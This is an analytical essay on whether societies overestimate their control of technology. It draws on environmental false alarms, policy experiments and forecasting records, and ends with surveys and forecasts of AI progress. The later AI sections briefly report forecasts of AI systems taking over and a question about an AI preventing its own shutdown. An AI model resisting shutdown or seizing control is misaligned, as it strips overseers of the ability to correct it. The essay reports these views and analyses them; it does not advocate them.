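Industries can learn this way only when the harm is sudden and visible, and the damage is small enough for them to survive their mistakes. An air crash leaves wreckage at a known time and place, while an asbestos death comes decades after exposure and may look like an ordinary cancer. Airlines also make more flights in a few minutes than the Shuttle made in 30 years, so they soon have plenty of data for measuring their safety.

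Even in aviation, regulators can fail to correct a known fault in time. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, regulators let the model keep flying while Boeing worked on a software fix. A second crashed in March 2019, and the two accidents killed 346 people. Regulators had noticed the fault after the first crash but overestimated how safely they could manage it until the fix was ready.

### Feared harms that did not come

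People can also underestimate how safe a technology is, or how well they can manage it. Both editions of the European Environment Agency's study concentrate on warnings that officials ignored. For the second edition, Hansen and Tickner looked for the opposite mistake, in which a government restricts something that turns out to be harmless. They searched the literature and interviewed experts. This produced 88 alleged examples, mostly from authors who thought regulation had gone too far, of which Hansen and Tickner accepted only four.

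About a third of the 88 supposed false alarms proved to be real risks, such as acid rain. In another third, the evidence was still unsettled. Most of the rest were alarms that no government had acted on, such as a supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer, cases where the critics had overlooked a second risk, or cases where the remedy would have created one. The four genuine false alarms concerned a crop disease, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and swine flu in 1976. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precautions.

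The study's definition of a false alarm makes that conclusion easier to reach. A case counted only if a regulator had acted and scientists later had at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the original danger did not exist. The unsettled cases therefore count against the critics, although some may prove harmless. If half of the roughly 29 unsettled cases proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about 18, or one in five cases. The definition also excludes any scare that led to no regulation, even if it frightened millions of people. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but such a scare is still a failure of foresight.

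In January 1976 a new flu virus infected a group of soldiers in New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919, and every earlier new strain had caused a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country at a cost of $135 million. The epidemic never came, but that does not prove the decision was wrong. The 1968 epidemic had cost $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of such a loss, the programme was worth its price as long as the chance of an epidemic exceeded about 7%, leaving aside any harm from the vaccine.

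But the vaccine caused harm, including some deaths. About 40 million people had received it, and the epidemic never came. One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, which would have kept the decision easy to correct, as Collingridge recommended. Other officials feared that the vaccine would then reach people too late, because in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had been given before the main outbreaks. They thought the harm from waiting might outweigh the benefit of being able to change course later.

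### Arguing from famous disasters

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) acknowledges that most of its cases are ones where people ignored early warnings. The agency chose them to learn why that happens, which is a good reason to study them, but cases chosen this way can't be used to calculate how often warnings are right.

Suppose industry introduces 1,000 new chemicals and 20 of them cause serious harm. Scientists warn early about 15 of those 20 and about 245 of the other 980. A government at the time would face 260 warnings, of which 15, or about 6%, were correct. A historian who later studies only the 20 harmful chemicals will miss the 245 false warnings, find that three-quarters of the cases had an early warning, and perhaps conclude that governments should have listened.

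| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 15 | 245 | 260 |
| No early warning | 5 | 735 | 740 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The warnings in this example are still useful. A chemical with a warning is about nine times as likely to be harmful as one without, so the government might reasonably test all 260 chemicals with warnings, but it could not tell from the warnings alone which 15 to ban. In the real cases, the quality of the evidence behind a warning also matters. The British study of 1930, which found scarred lungs in most long-serving asbestos workers, was much stronger evidence than a doctor's report of one patient's story.

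A list of famous disasters also leaves out harms that people prevented. If a company finds that a new solvent damages the liver and abandons it before sale, few people outside the company may ever hear of it. Such a list therefore makes control look rarer than it is. A list of successful products would make control look more common than it is, because it would omit the failures and might include technologies whose harms have yet to appear, as it would have included CFCs until 1974.

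Hindsight adds to the problem, since a reader who knows the outcome notices Henderson's prediction about lead and forgets the experts who said the opposite. The agency asked contributors to its first volume to judge decisions by the spirit of the times. That helps, but they still had to choose which old documents to quote. The airline and Shuttle figures are more reliable in this respect because they include every flight, safe or not. Historians have no comparable list of new chemicals and the warnings about them.

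## The argument that societies act on thin evidence

In some historical cases, individual companies and governments misjudged their control over a technology. Some scholars argue that whole modern societies make this mistake because technology has changed how their members think and act. If they are right, these societies often act on *thin evidence*, which is too sparse, indirect or weak to settle the question a decision depends on, and they seldom notice how thin it is.

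### How technology could create a false sense of control

Van der Leeuw and Dirks argued in 2024 that Euro-American societies act on thin evidence. *The evolution of knowledge processing and the sustainability conundrum* (Grumbach and van der Leeuw, 2021) had already set out much of the reasoning.

Grumbach and van der Leeuw start from the premise that people notice and measure a limited number of features of the world, but their actions can change any number of others. Their example is the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in the United States, which collapsed in 1940, a few months after it opened. A moderate wind had set off a self-reinforcing flutter, which surprised engineers at the time.

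This premise is hard to dispute, but it doesn't prove much, because most of the effects that people overlook are trivial. A bridge cools the water in its shade, for example, and its designers can safely ignore this. People can also reduce the mismatch, as they did after the collapse by adding flutter to engineering textbooks.

The next premise is that a new category is *open*, meaning that people group things that seem alike and remain ready to regroup them. It may later become *closed*, with a fixed definition, and people then treat whatever doesn't fit as noise. For example, a doctor who sees several patients with similar unexplained symptoms has an open category. Once the illness has a name and an official checklist, the category is closed, and a patient who lacks one listed symptom may go home without a diagnosis.

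Technology and institutions then fix closed categories in place. A census database has columns only for what its designers thought worth recording, so clerks have nowhere to enter anything else. People also adapt their actions to the machines they use, and those actions become routine. Van der Leeuw and Dirks think that over the past two centuries this has turned Euro-American societies away from exploring a changing world. These societies have become good at repeating known responses to known problems, but do not understand the underlying processes.

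The last premise is that people conclude they are in control when everything their society measures seems to be in order. They then intervene more boldly, cause new side effects, and respond by seeking tighter control. For example, a town might straighten its river to prevent floods, find that the faster water floods the next town, and then help pay for higher walls there.

The argument is weakest where it infers false belief from routine. People can follow a routine because they doubt themselves, as pilots do when they read a checklist before take-off. Nobody measured how much control Europeans thought they had in 1750, so there is no figure to compare with today's. A medieval village that held a procession to end a drought may have overestimated its influence at least as much as any modern ministry does.

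Grumbach and van der Leeuw also describe a case where standard categories helped people learn. Since the mid-19th century, meteorologists have built an international system for measuring the weather. This was possible only because stations in different countries recorded the same things in comparable ways. In 1967 researchers produced a physically realistic computer model of the climate. A three-dimensional model followed in 1975 and predicted that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by more than 2°C. Later observations have confirmed the trend that such models predicted.

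Governments have nevertheless responded mildly to climate scientists' warnings. Grumbach and van der Leeuw attribute much of this to the narrow range of information that the sciences collect. But a government may know that its climate policy is inadequate and keep it anyway because it fears how voters would react to higher fuel prices. Such a government is failing to act on strong evidence, and it need not be mistaken about how much control it has.

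The synopsis of Para Limes' 2023 Stockholm conference, *Illusion of Control*, goes further, claiming that humans have no control over the consequences of the changes they make to their world. Cleary (2024), in *The Failure of Constructive Collective Action When We Need It Most*, agrees, citing the nature of complex systems, the limits of human cognition, and the poor instruments available to governments. These are good reasons to expect limited control, but they cannot show that people have none. For example, governments signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, which is now recovering.

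Cleary's main example is the war in Ukraine. According to Cleary, Vladimir Putin expected military force and Europe's dependence on Russian gas to make the United States and NATO accept his proposals for European security. If so, one leader badly overestimated his influence. Cleary also blames Western overconfidence after the Soviet collapse, but mentions that Russian officials were publicly objecting to NATO's expansion by 1997. Thin evidence does not explain that part of the failure, because Western governments had plenty of evidence of Russian opinion.

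### Technology as evolution

The computer scientist Edward Lee reaches a similar conclusion from a different argument. In *Are We Losing Control?*, Lee (2022) rejects what he calls "digital creationism", the idea that every feature of a technology results from somebody's deliberate decision. He thinks technologies evolve much as living things do. Engineers introduce variations, most of which come from the tools, libraries and programming languages they already have. Users and their culture then determine which variations spread. Lee illustrates this with an example from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote that Breton fishermen copied their boats from other boats. Bad boats sank before anyone could copy them, so the sea determined which designs survived.

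Lee reports that for most of his 40 years as an engineer he thought his designs resulted purely from his own decisions. This is only one man's recollection, but it is direct evidence of a belief about control, and the argument about closed categories has no such evidence.

The comparison with evolution has limits, because engineers have some foresight. A boatbuilder who widens a hull is trying to make the boat steadier and can test it in the harbour, whereas genetic mutations occur regardless of whether they will help the organism. Selection can also give people what they want without foresight, since fishermen want boats that float and the ones that sink are lost. Software spreads if people keep using it, but that is a less reliable test of whether it does them good, since a person may open an app fifty times a day and wish they didn't.

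Lee concludes that people never had control over technology but can nudge it, as a series of gentle nudges can turn a supertanker. However, a person whose nudge makes the desired outcome more likely has some influence, and a supertanker's captain reaches port reliably. The argument is therefore better evidence that people have slow, partial control than that they have none. Lee also suspects that privacy laws have achieved little because they try to change how companies behave, while users keep accepting terms that they haven't read. A government that accepted this view would regulate how people use a technology and teach them about it, as well as regulating its makers.

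*A Delusion of Control* (2024) applies the idea of misplaced confidence to the global networks that supply food, energy, medicine and finance. These are complex adaptive systems, in which many parts respond to one another without anyone directing the whole. The paper describes the belief that individuals or societies can fully control such systems as "a dangerous optimism bias". It also rejects resignation and recommends studying the networks and designing government around the risks they create.

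Few officials would claim full control over the world's food supply, so the paper's target may be a belief that hardly anyone holds. But people can overestimate their control of a network without believing that they fully control it. Suppose a hospital buys a medicine from two suppliers, each of which fails to deliver in 1% of months. If their failures are unrelated, both will fail together in one month out of 10,000. But if half of each supplier's failures happen because the same factory has stopped making an ingredient, both will fail together in about one month out of 200. The hospital could know each supplier's failure rate exactly and still underestimate the risk of both failing together by a factor of about 50.

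### From biased individuals to biased institutions

None of these arguments depends on individuals being overconfident. Van der Leeuw and Dirks place the error in shared categories and routines. Langer's experiments on gamblers, and the finding by Rebar and colleagues that people start about two-thirds of their daily behaviours out of habit, therefore neither support nor refute them. Inferring a society's bias from such studies would require showing how its institutions handle individual mistakes.

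An institution's rules can cancel its members' mistakes or make them worse. Suppose three inspectors examine every new product. Each wrongly passes 20% of the harmful products and wrongly rejects 20% of the safe ones, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| Rule for approving a product | Harmful products approved | Safe products rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Any one inspector can approve it | 48.8% | 0.8% |
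| At least two must approve it | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| All three must approve it | 0.8% | 48.8% |

The same three inspectors can make a reckless, balanced or timid agency, depending on the rule. Under two of the rules, the agency is also worse than a single inspector at one of its tasks. If the inspectors all rely on the same faulty test from the manufacturer, however, they will make their mistakes together, and the agency will approve 20% of harmful products under every rule, although three signatures may make it feel safer than one.

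An institution can be biased even when none of its members is. Suppose ten engineers estimate the cost of a tunnel that will cost £100 million, and their estimates follow a bell curve around the true figure with a standard deviation of £10 million. A government that averages the ten estimates will typically be wrong by about £3 million in either direction. If it gives the job to whoever offers the lowest estimate, it will expect to pay about £85 million and will be short by about £15 million.

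Two groups of economists have observed governments directly, by tracking what officials did with the results of good research.

### Brazilian mayors and research findings

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with local governments in Brazil, where mayors have considerable power over policy.

In one of them, 764 officials from 579 municipalities, most of them mayors, estimated how much an early-childhood programme would raise test scores in their own area. They could then learn the result of a real study by giving up some of their tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they offered tickets worth about US$36. Officials who saw a result moved their estimates towards it. They did not favour results that confirmed their beliefs, or good news over bad, although earlier research by Vivalt and Coville had found that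 policymakers respond more to good news. About a quarter of the officials did not change their estimates.

The officials were less good at telling strong evidence from weak. They gave large studies more weight than small ones, but not by enough. If someone gives a study the weight *w* and their earlier belief the weight 1 − *w*, then under simple assumptions the ratio *w*/(1 − *w*) should rise in proportion to the number of people in the study. A study in Colombia had 10.9 times as many participants as one in Jamaica, but the officials' ratio for it was only 1.8 times as high. One American study had 37.9 times as many participants as another, and the ratio for it was 5.4 times as high.

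If an official gives the small Jamaican study a weight of 20%, which is a ratio of 0.25, they should give the Colombian study a ratio of about 2.7, or a weight of 73%. An official who multiplied the ratio by only 1.8 would give the Colombian study a weight of 31%.

Hjort and colleagues cannot tell whether the officials trusted small studies too much or large ones too little. Only excessive trust in small studies would mean that officials were treating thin evidence as strong. The officials may also have had reasons other than statistical precision for their choices. In a follow-up survey, 59% of those who preferred large studies gave precision as their reason, while others mentioned that such studies were more likely to have tested a programme at full scale.

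The other experiment, which involved 1,818 mayors who attended a national convention in 2016, measured what the governments did. Hjort and colleagues invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter described trials showing that such letters work. In Peru, for example, a simple reminder had raised compliance by 10%, and one with an added note that most people pay on time had raised it by 20%. Of those invited, 37.9% attended.

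Interviewers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later and reached someone in 81% of them. Of the municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 31.7% used reminders. Attending the session raised a municipality's chance of using them by 10.3 percentage points, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. Because most invited mayors did not attend, the invitation raised adoption by only about four points.

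Officials' beliefs changed too. In municipalities that were not invited, their guesses about the effect of the letters were about 7 points away from the 12% that the presenter reported. Attendance reduced this error by about a fifth. Tax officials who had not been at the convention also made better guesses, so the information had spread within the local government.

This is good evidence that some governments will change a policy when somebody brings them research, but weaker evidence that the research itself persuaded them. Mayors may have adopted the letters because the session reminded them of the option, or because they trusted the organisation that ran the convention. A recommendation without the research might have worked as well. Reminder letters are also cheap and uncontroversial, so mayors might not respond the same way to research supporting a more costly or disputed policy, such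 as closing a factory.

### American cities and their own trials

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) studied governments that had produced the evidence themselves, whereas the mayors had heard about research from elsewhere. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 American cities ran 73 randomised trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that helps governments test small changes in how they communicate. In a typical trial, some people with unpaid traffic fines received the city's usual letter and others received a simpler one. The new versions raised the response rate by an average of 1.9 percentage points, from 15.1% among people who did not get them.

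When DellaVigna and colleagues contacted the city departments from 2021 onwards, they found that the cities had adopted the tested version after only 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%, even though the changes were cheap, city staff had helped to design them, and lawyers and politicians had already approved them.

The researchers also asked 118 people, including academics and government staff, to predict the results. DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) give the counts in a policy brief with the same title.

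| Type of trial | Predicted adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or negative effect | 11% | 25% (4 of 16) |
| Positive effect, not statistically significant | 23% | 25% (6 of 24) |
| Positive and statistically significant effect | 47% | 30% (10 of 33) |
| Tested a new message | 30% | 12% (6 of 52) |
| Changed an existing message | 41% | 67% (14 of 21) |

The strength of the evidence made surprisingly little difference to adoption, but there were too few trials to rule out a moderate effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the adoption rate of versions with significant results, compared with the others, runs from 15 percentage points lower to 26 points higher. Cities also adopted 38% of the versions in the top third by effect size and 17% of those in the bottom third, but this gap could also be chance.

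Whether the city already sent such a message mattered far more. The difference was just as large for emails, which cost almost nothing to send, as for printed letters, so the price of paper and stamps does not explain it. It was also just as large when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the same city, so it is unlikely to have arisen simply because well-run cities had more existing messages. They think the main cause is organisational inertia. If a department posts a tax reminder every January, somebody only has to change the wording. If it sent a letter for the first time during a trial, nobody has the job of sending it again. When cities did not adopt a new message after a trial, they sent nothing afterwards.

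The existing messages also show a routine helping a government use evidence. When a trial of an existing message found a significant benefit, the city adopted the new version in 9 of 10 cases (90%), compared with 5 of 11 (45%) otherwise. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 6% of the time. Together with the counts in the table, these figures imply that cities kept only 1 of the 23 new messages that had clearly worked.

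If the effects had lasted, adopting every successful version would have improved the outcomes the cities cared about by 2.70 points on average. The versions that cities did adopt would have improved them by 0.89 points, a third as much. The improvement would have been 2.31 of a possible 3.24 points for existing messages, but only 0.32 of 2.48 for new ones.

These results partly support van der Leeuw and Dirks. Cities kept doing what they had done before, and the existing routine largely determined which evidence had any effect. But the officials do not seem to have been under an illusion, since years later they correctly remembered a trial's result in 14 of the 15 cases where they mentioned one. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked city staff what would help them to adopt a successful message, the staff rated "stronger evidence" among the least helpful options and support from senior decision-makers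 as the most helpful. One respondent explained that evaluation came on top of people's regular jobs, so they did not prioritize it unless their manager expected it.

In both countries, good evidence was available, but governments often did not use it. Neither study measured how often governments decide on thin evidence, which is a different problem. A city that forgets to send a useful letter fails to collect some fines despite having evidence that the letter works, whereas a regulator approving a new chemical may have no trial to consult, because nobody has yet studied the effects of thirty years' exposure.

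### When acting on thin evidence is right

Thin evidence is often all that is available, and waiting for more carries risks. Writers on AI policy call the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting the "evidence dilemma", but it arises with any new technology.

Suppose a company has a new product that will gain society 10 if it is safe and lose 100 if it is harmful. A year's study would cost 1 and reveal any harm, in which case the company would drop the product. If the chance of harm is 5%, the expected values are:

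Release now: (0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 100) = 4.5

Study first: (0.95 × 10) − 1 = 8.5

The study is clearly worthwhile. But if the company could withdraw a harmful product quickly, so that the loss was only 10 instead of 100, releasing it now would be worth 9.5 − 0.5 = 9.0 and would be the better choice, even though the evidence is just as thin.

The study is worth doing when the chance of harm, multiplied by the loss the study would prevent, exceeds its cost. If the study costs 1, the chance of harm must be above 1% for a loss of 100 and above 10% for a loss of 10.

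Suppose the loss is 100 and the chance of harm is 5%, but the company believes the chance is 0.5%. It calculates that releasing now is worth 9.95 − 0.5 = 9.45 and studying first is worth 8.95, so it releases the product. The true expected value of releasing now is 4.5. The company's arithmetic is correct and its decision follows from its beliefs, but it was wrong to treat 0.5% as a known fact.

| The company's mistake | What it does | True value of that choice | Value of the better choice |
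|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the chance of harm is 0.5% when it is 5% | Releases | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Thinks it could limit the loss to 10 when the loss would be 100 | Releases | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Thinks the chance of harm is 5% when it is 0.5% | Studies | 8.95 | 9.45 |
| Thinks the loss would be 100 when it could limit it to 10 | Studies | 8.5 | 9.0 |

In this example, overestimating foresight and overestimating the ability to correct mistakes each lead to a loss of 4, while too much caution leads to a loss of only 0.5. This comparison depends on the numbers chosen. If a year's delay reduced the benefit by 8, as it might for a vaccine during an epidemic, releasing at a 5% chance of harm would be worth 4.5 and waiting only 1.5. A government that believed the chance of harm was 10% would wait, and lose 3.

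To avoid the mistake, a company needs to allow for the possibility that its analysis is wrong, but it doesn't need to know the true chance of harm. Suppose its engineers calculate a 0.5% chance of harm, but there is one chance in ten that they have overlooked something and the real figure is 10%. The overall chance is then (0.9 × 0.5%) + (0.1 × 10%) = 1.45%. This is above the 1% threshold, so the company should do the study, even though its engineers are probably right.

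More research helps only if it can find the harm. Some harms take decades to appear, as lung cancer from asbestos did. If a year's study had a 10% chance of revealing such a harm, it would prevent an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is less than the study costs. The company would do better to release the product at once or to look for a better test. If it did the study anyway and found nothing, the chance of harm would fall only from 5% to about 4.5%. The committee that spent seven months on leaded petrol was right to treat its favourable result as provisional.

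## Surveys of belief about controlling AI, and scored forecasts of its progress

A company that overrates its foresight, or its ability to limit losses, may release a product it should have studied first. AI is a good subject for testing whether people overrate themselves in these ways, because experts and leaders have said a great deal about who will control it, and forecasters have made dated predictions of its progress that others can now score.

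### Who people think is in control

Pew Research Center's *Themes from those who expect tech will not be designed to allow* (2023) collects comments from technology experts who did not expect designers to let people easily control most of their AI-aided decisions by 2035. The largest group thought powerful companies and governments had little reason to give users more control. Others said people prefer convenience, and most had not used the controls already available. A third group thought AI systems were becoming too complex for users to direct.

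Pew published these comments because they came from people on one side of the question, so they cannot show how common the view is. The experts were also describing other people's control, not how much control those people thought they had. However, one of them, Rich Miller of the technology firm Telematica, expected AI products to give users the illusion that they were supervising an assistant. He thought this could be important in getting people to adopt the products and keep using them.

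Believing that ordinary users have little say is different from believing that nobody is in control. Ben Waber, who runs a company that analyses workplace behaviour, told Pew that humans would go on controlling these systems, but only those with power inside organisations. Peter Lunenfeld, a professor of design at UCLA, thought that people had rarely or never controlled important decisions. Someone who answers "no" when asked whether humans control AI might therefore mean that she can't turn off a feature on her phone, that her government can't restrain a company, or that nobody can restrain the machines.

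Specialists also have difficulty with the word "control". In November 2026 the forecaster Eli Lifland wrote that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces some of the replies in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on his AI newsletter. One reader asked whether this meant something concrete, such as an AI that prevents people from shutting it down. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" complained that some people use the phrase as a euphemism for human extinction and others for a gradual loss of influence. A survey that asked about "losing control" without defining it would combine answers about these different fears.

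Some people who follow AI closely doubt that humans will manage it well. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a forecasting survey that 421 people answered, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, analysed the results. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job better and more cheaply than humans would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction. Most respondents found the survey through social media or the site's newsletter, and they tended to be early in their careers and to expect rapid progress. Their answers are therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe, and even less reliable as a guide to what the public believes.

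In late 2025, only about 0.6% of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The others may have thought AI was under control, or they may have felt powerless over it but worried more about prices. A more useful survey question would be how much influence people think they have over a particular outcome, such as whether an employer uses AI to judge their job application.

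### What leaders said in November 2026

In late November 2026, people in the AI industry argued publicly over whether humans should ever hand power to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that critics accused Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, of planning such a handover. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, give AI decision-making power. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, both said humans should stay in charge.

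Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car.

Governments used similar language. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that, by China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

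Nearly all of these statements are about what should happen, and a chief executive can insist that humans should stay in charge without believing that they will. Only the view that Axios attributed to some Anthropic employees included a prediction, which was that people would give control away. Mowshowitz argues in *AI #197* that saying a handover is not the plan does not amount to having a plan, because strong pressures will push people towards a handover once a superintelligence exists.

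The speakers might have been more or less confident in private than they sounded. Public statements by people with products to sell are poor evidence of what they believe, as with the lead industry's assurances in the 1920s, and governments also have reasons to sound in control.

Researchers and forecasters made the clearest predictions, which were pessimistic. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI safety, thought AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz himself considered a loss of control during 2027 unlikely but realistic. Neither overestimates human control, though both could turn out to have underestimated it. They could also be right that control is slipping but wrong about when, and only the timing can be checked against a record.

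### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Some of the 169 participants were experts on the subjects, and others were superforecasters, the people with the best records in earlier tournaments. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve.

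| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Trained forecasters start from how often similar events have happened. This usually works well, but it may have misled the superforecasters here because past AI systems had improved more slowly.

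The experts and superforecasters overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

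The experts were therefore more hopeful than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. They may have been more accurate about AI because they knew more about it, or because they were enthusiastic about their own field and it happened to do unusually well.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Such rules work well for unlikely events that do not happen and quantities that change slowly, which were the subject of many questions. On the AI tests, however, a forecast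 of no change would have been badly wrong. A forecaster can therefore have a good average score but fail on the few questions where the world changed fast, which may be the ones that matter most to a government.

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which supports the idea that groups can judge better than their members. However, the participants who were most accurate about the near future were no more or less worried about human extinction than the others, so a government can't use these results to decide whose warnings about 2100 to believe.

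### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The respondents to the AI Digest survey had a much easier task because they were predicting only about a year ahead. They also expected AI to improve quickly. The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025. The starting values include the results of OpenAI's o3 model, which came out while the survey was open.

| Measure | Start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
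| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple office tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
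| Americans who call technology the most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Respondents underestimated scores on Cybench, partly because some thought companies would avoid publishing scores that made their products look dangerous. They overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Some had correctly reasoned that companies were competing hard on that test, and Epoch AI could not fully explain why scores fell short of the forecast.

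In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI and careers, compares forecasts by several groups with events up to October 2026. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and that AI experts did somewhat better. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters thought that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. It did so in April.

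Todd made the same mistake. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI systems reached 94% in September 2026. Todd says he guessed too low partly because progress had sped up in 2024 and he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He says he also expected scores to rise by a fixed number of points when he should have expected them to multiply. If a score of 2% doubles every six months, it reaches 32% after two years. Someone who sees it rise from 2% to 4% and expects two more points every six months will predict only 10% for the same date.

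AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026. Two months later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

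Todd says that only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and not by much. A reader who expected whatever they promised within six months to take 6 to 18 months would have forecast well. Other assessments are harsher. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, judges that four of the five best-known predictions to have come due were wrong. The four include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that it would soon write 90% of code.

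The two assessments can both be right. A development that arrives a year late is a complete miss on a yes-or-no scorecard, but a small error for someone deciding when to prepare for it. The website also collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, and those with the shortest deadlines come due first, so its early results mainly cover the boldest claims. Counting hits and misses also reveals little about calibration. The annual State of AI Report graded 69 of its own predictions and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That would be excellent calibration if each prediction had been given a 50% chance, but poor calibration if each had been given 90%.

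### Biased forecasts and narrow ranges

Most of these forecasts of capability were too low, which is a bias. Overprecision is a different fault, in which the forecaster's ranges are too narrow. Suppose a forecaster predicts five test scores, gives a range of ten points either side of each guess, and all five results are 15 points above her guesses. She could have fixed every range by moving it up 15 points. If some results had been 15 points above her guesses and others 15 points below, moving every range the same way would not have fixed them all, and she would have needed wider ones.

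The two faults are hard to tell apart when the errors have a common cause. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave the four AI results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the results were independent, the probability of all four would be the product, about 1 in 32,000, and a forecaster with reasonable uncertainty should almost never be so surprised. But the same improvements in AI raised all four scores. If the least likely result could happen only along with the other three, the probability of all four would be 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. For the domain experts, the same two calculations give about 1 in 500 and 1 in 12.

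The truth lies somewhere between these extremes, so the tournament gives stronger evidence that people were biased about AI than that they were overconfident. Someone who predicts forty things about AI makes a separate judgment about each, but all forty also depend on her view of how fast the field is moving. She can be far too confident in that view even if she is careful about each separate judgment.

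Todd made too few forecasts to settle the question. Three results fell within his ranges and two exceeded them. If he meant each range to have an 80% chance of containing the result, and the results were independent, three or fewer of the five would fall within his ranges about a quarter of the time by chance.

### A forecast that kept changing

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, became famous in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI research and becomes superintelligent in 2027. Its members have since checked their predictions and published their changes of mind, so readers can follow their beliefs almost quarter by quarter.

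The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed in the scenario. For example, the group had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, and the best system scored 74.5%. Revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion for OpenAI compared with a forecast of $18 billion. A simple average of the individual predictions would have given 75% instead of 65%, but nearly half of them concerned computing power, and the group did not want that subject to dominate.

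During 2025 the group had moved its predictions for advanced AI further into the future, and in 2026 it moved them back.

| Date | What the group concluded |
|---|---|
| During 2025 | Advanced AI would come later than they had thought |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Little change, and "somewhat more confident" |
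| November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 |

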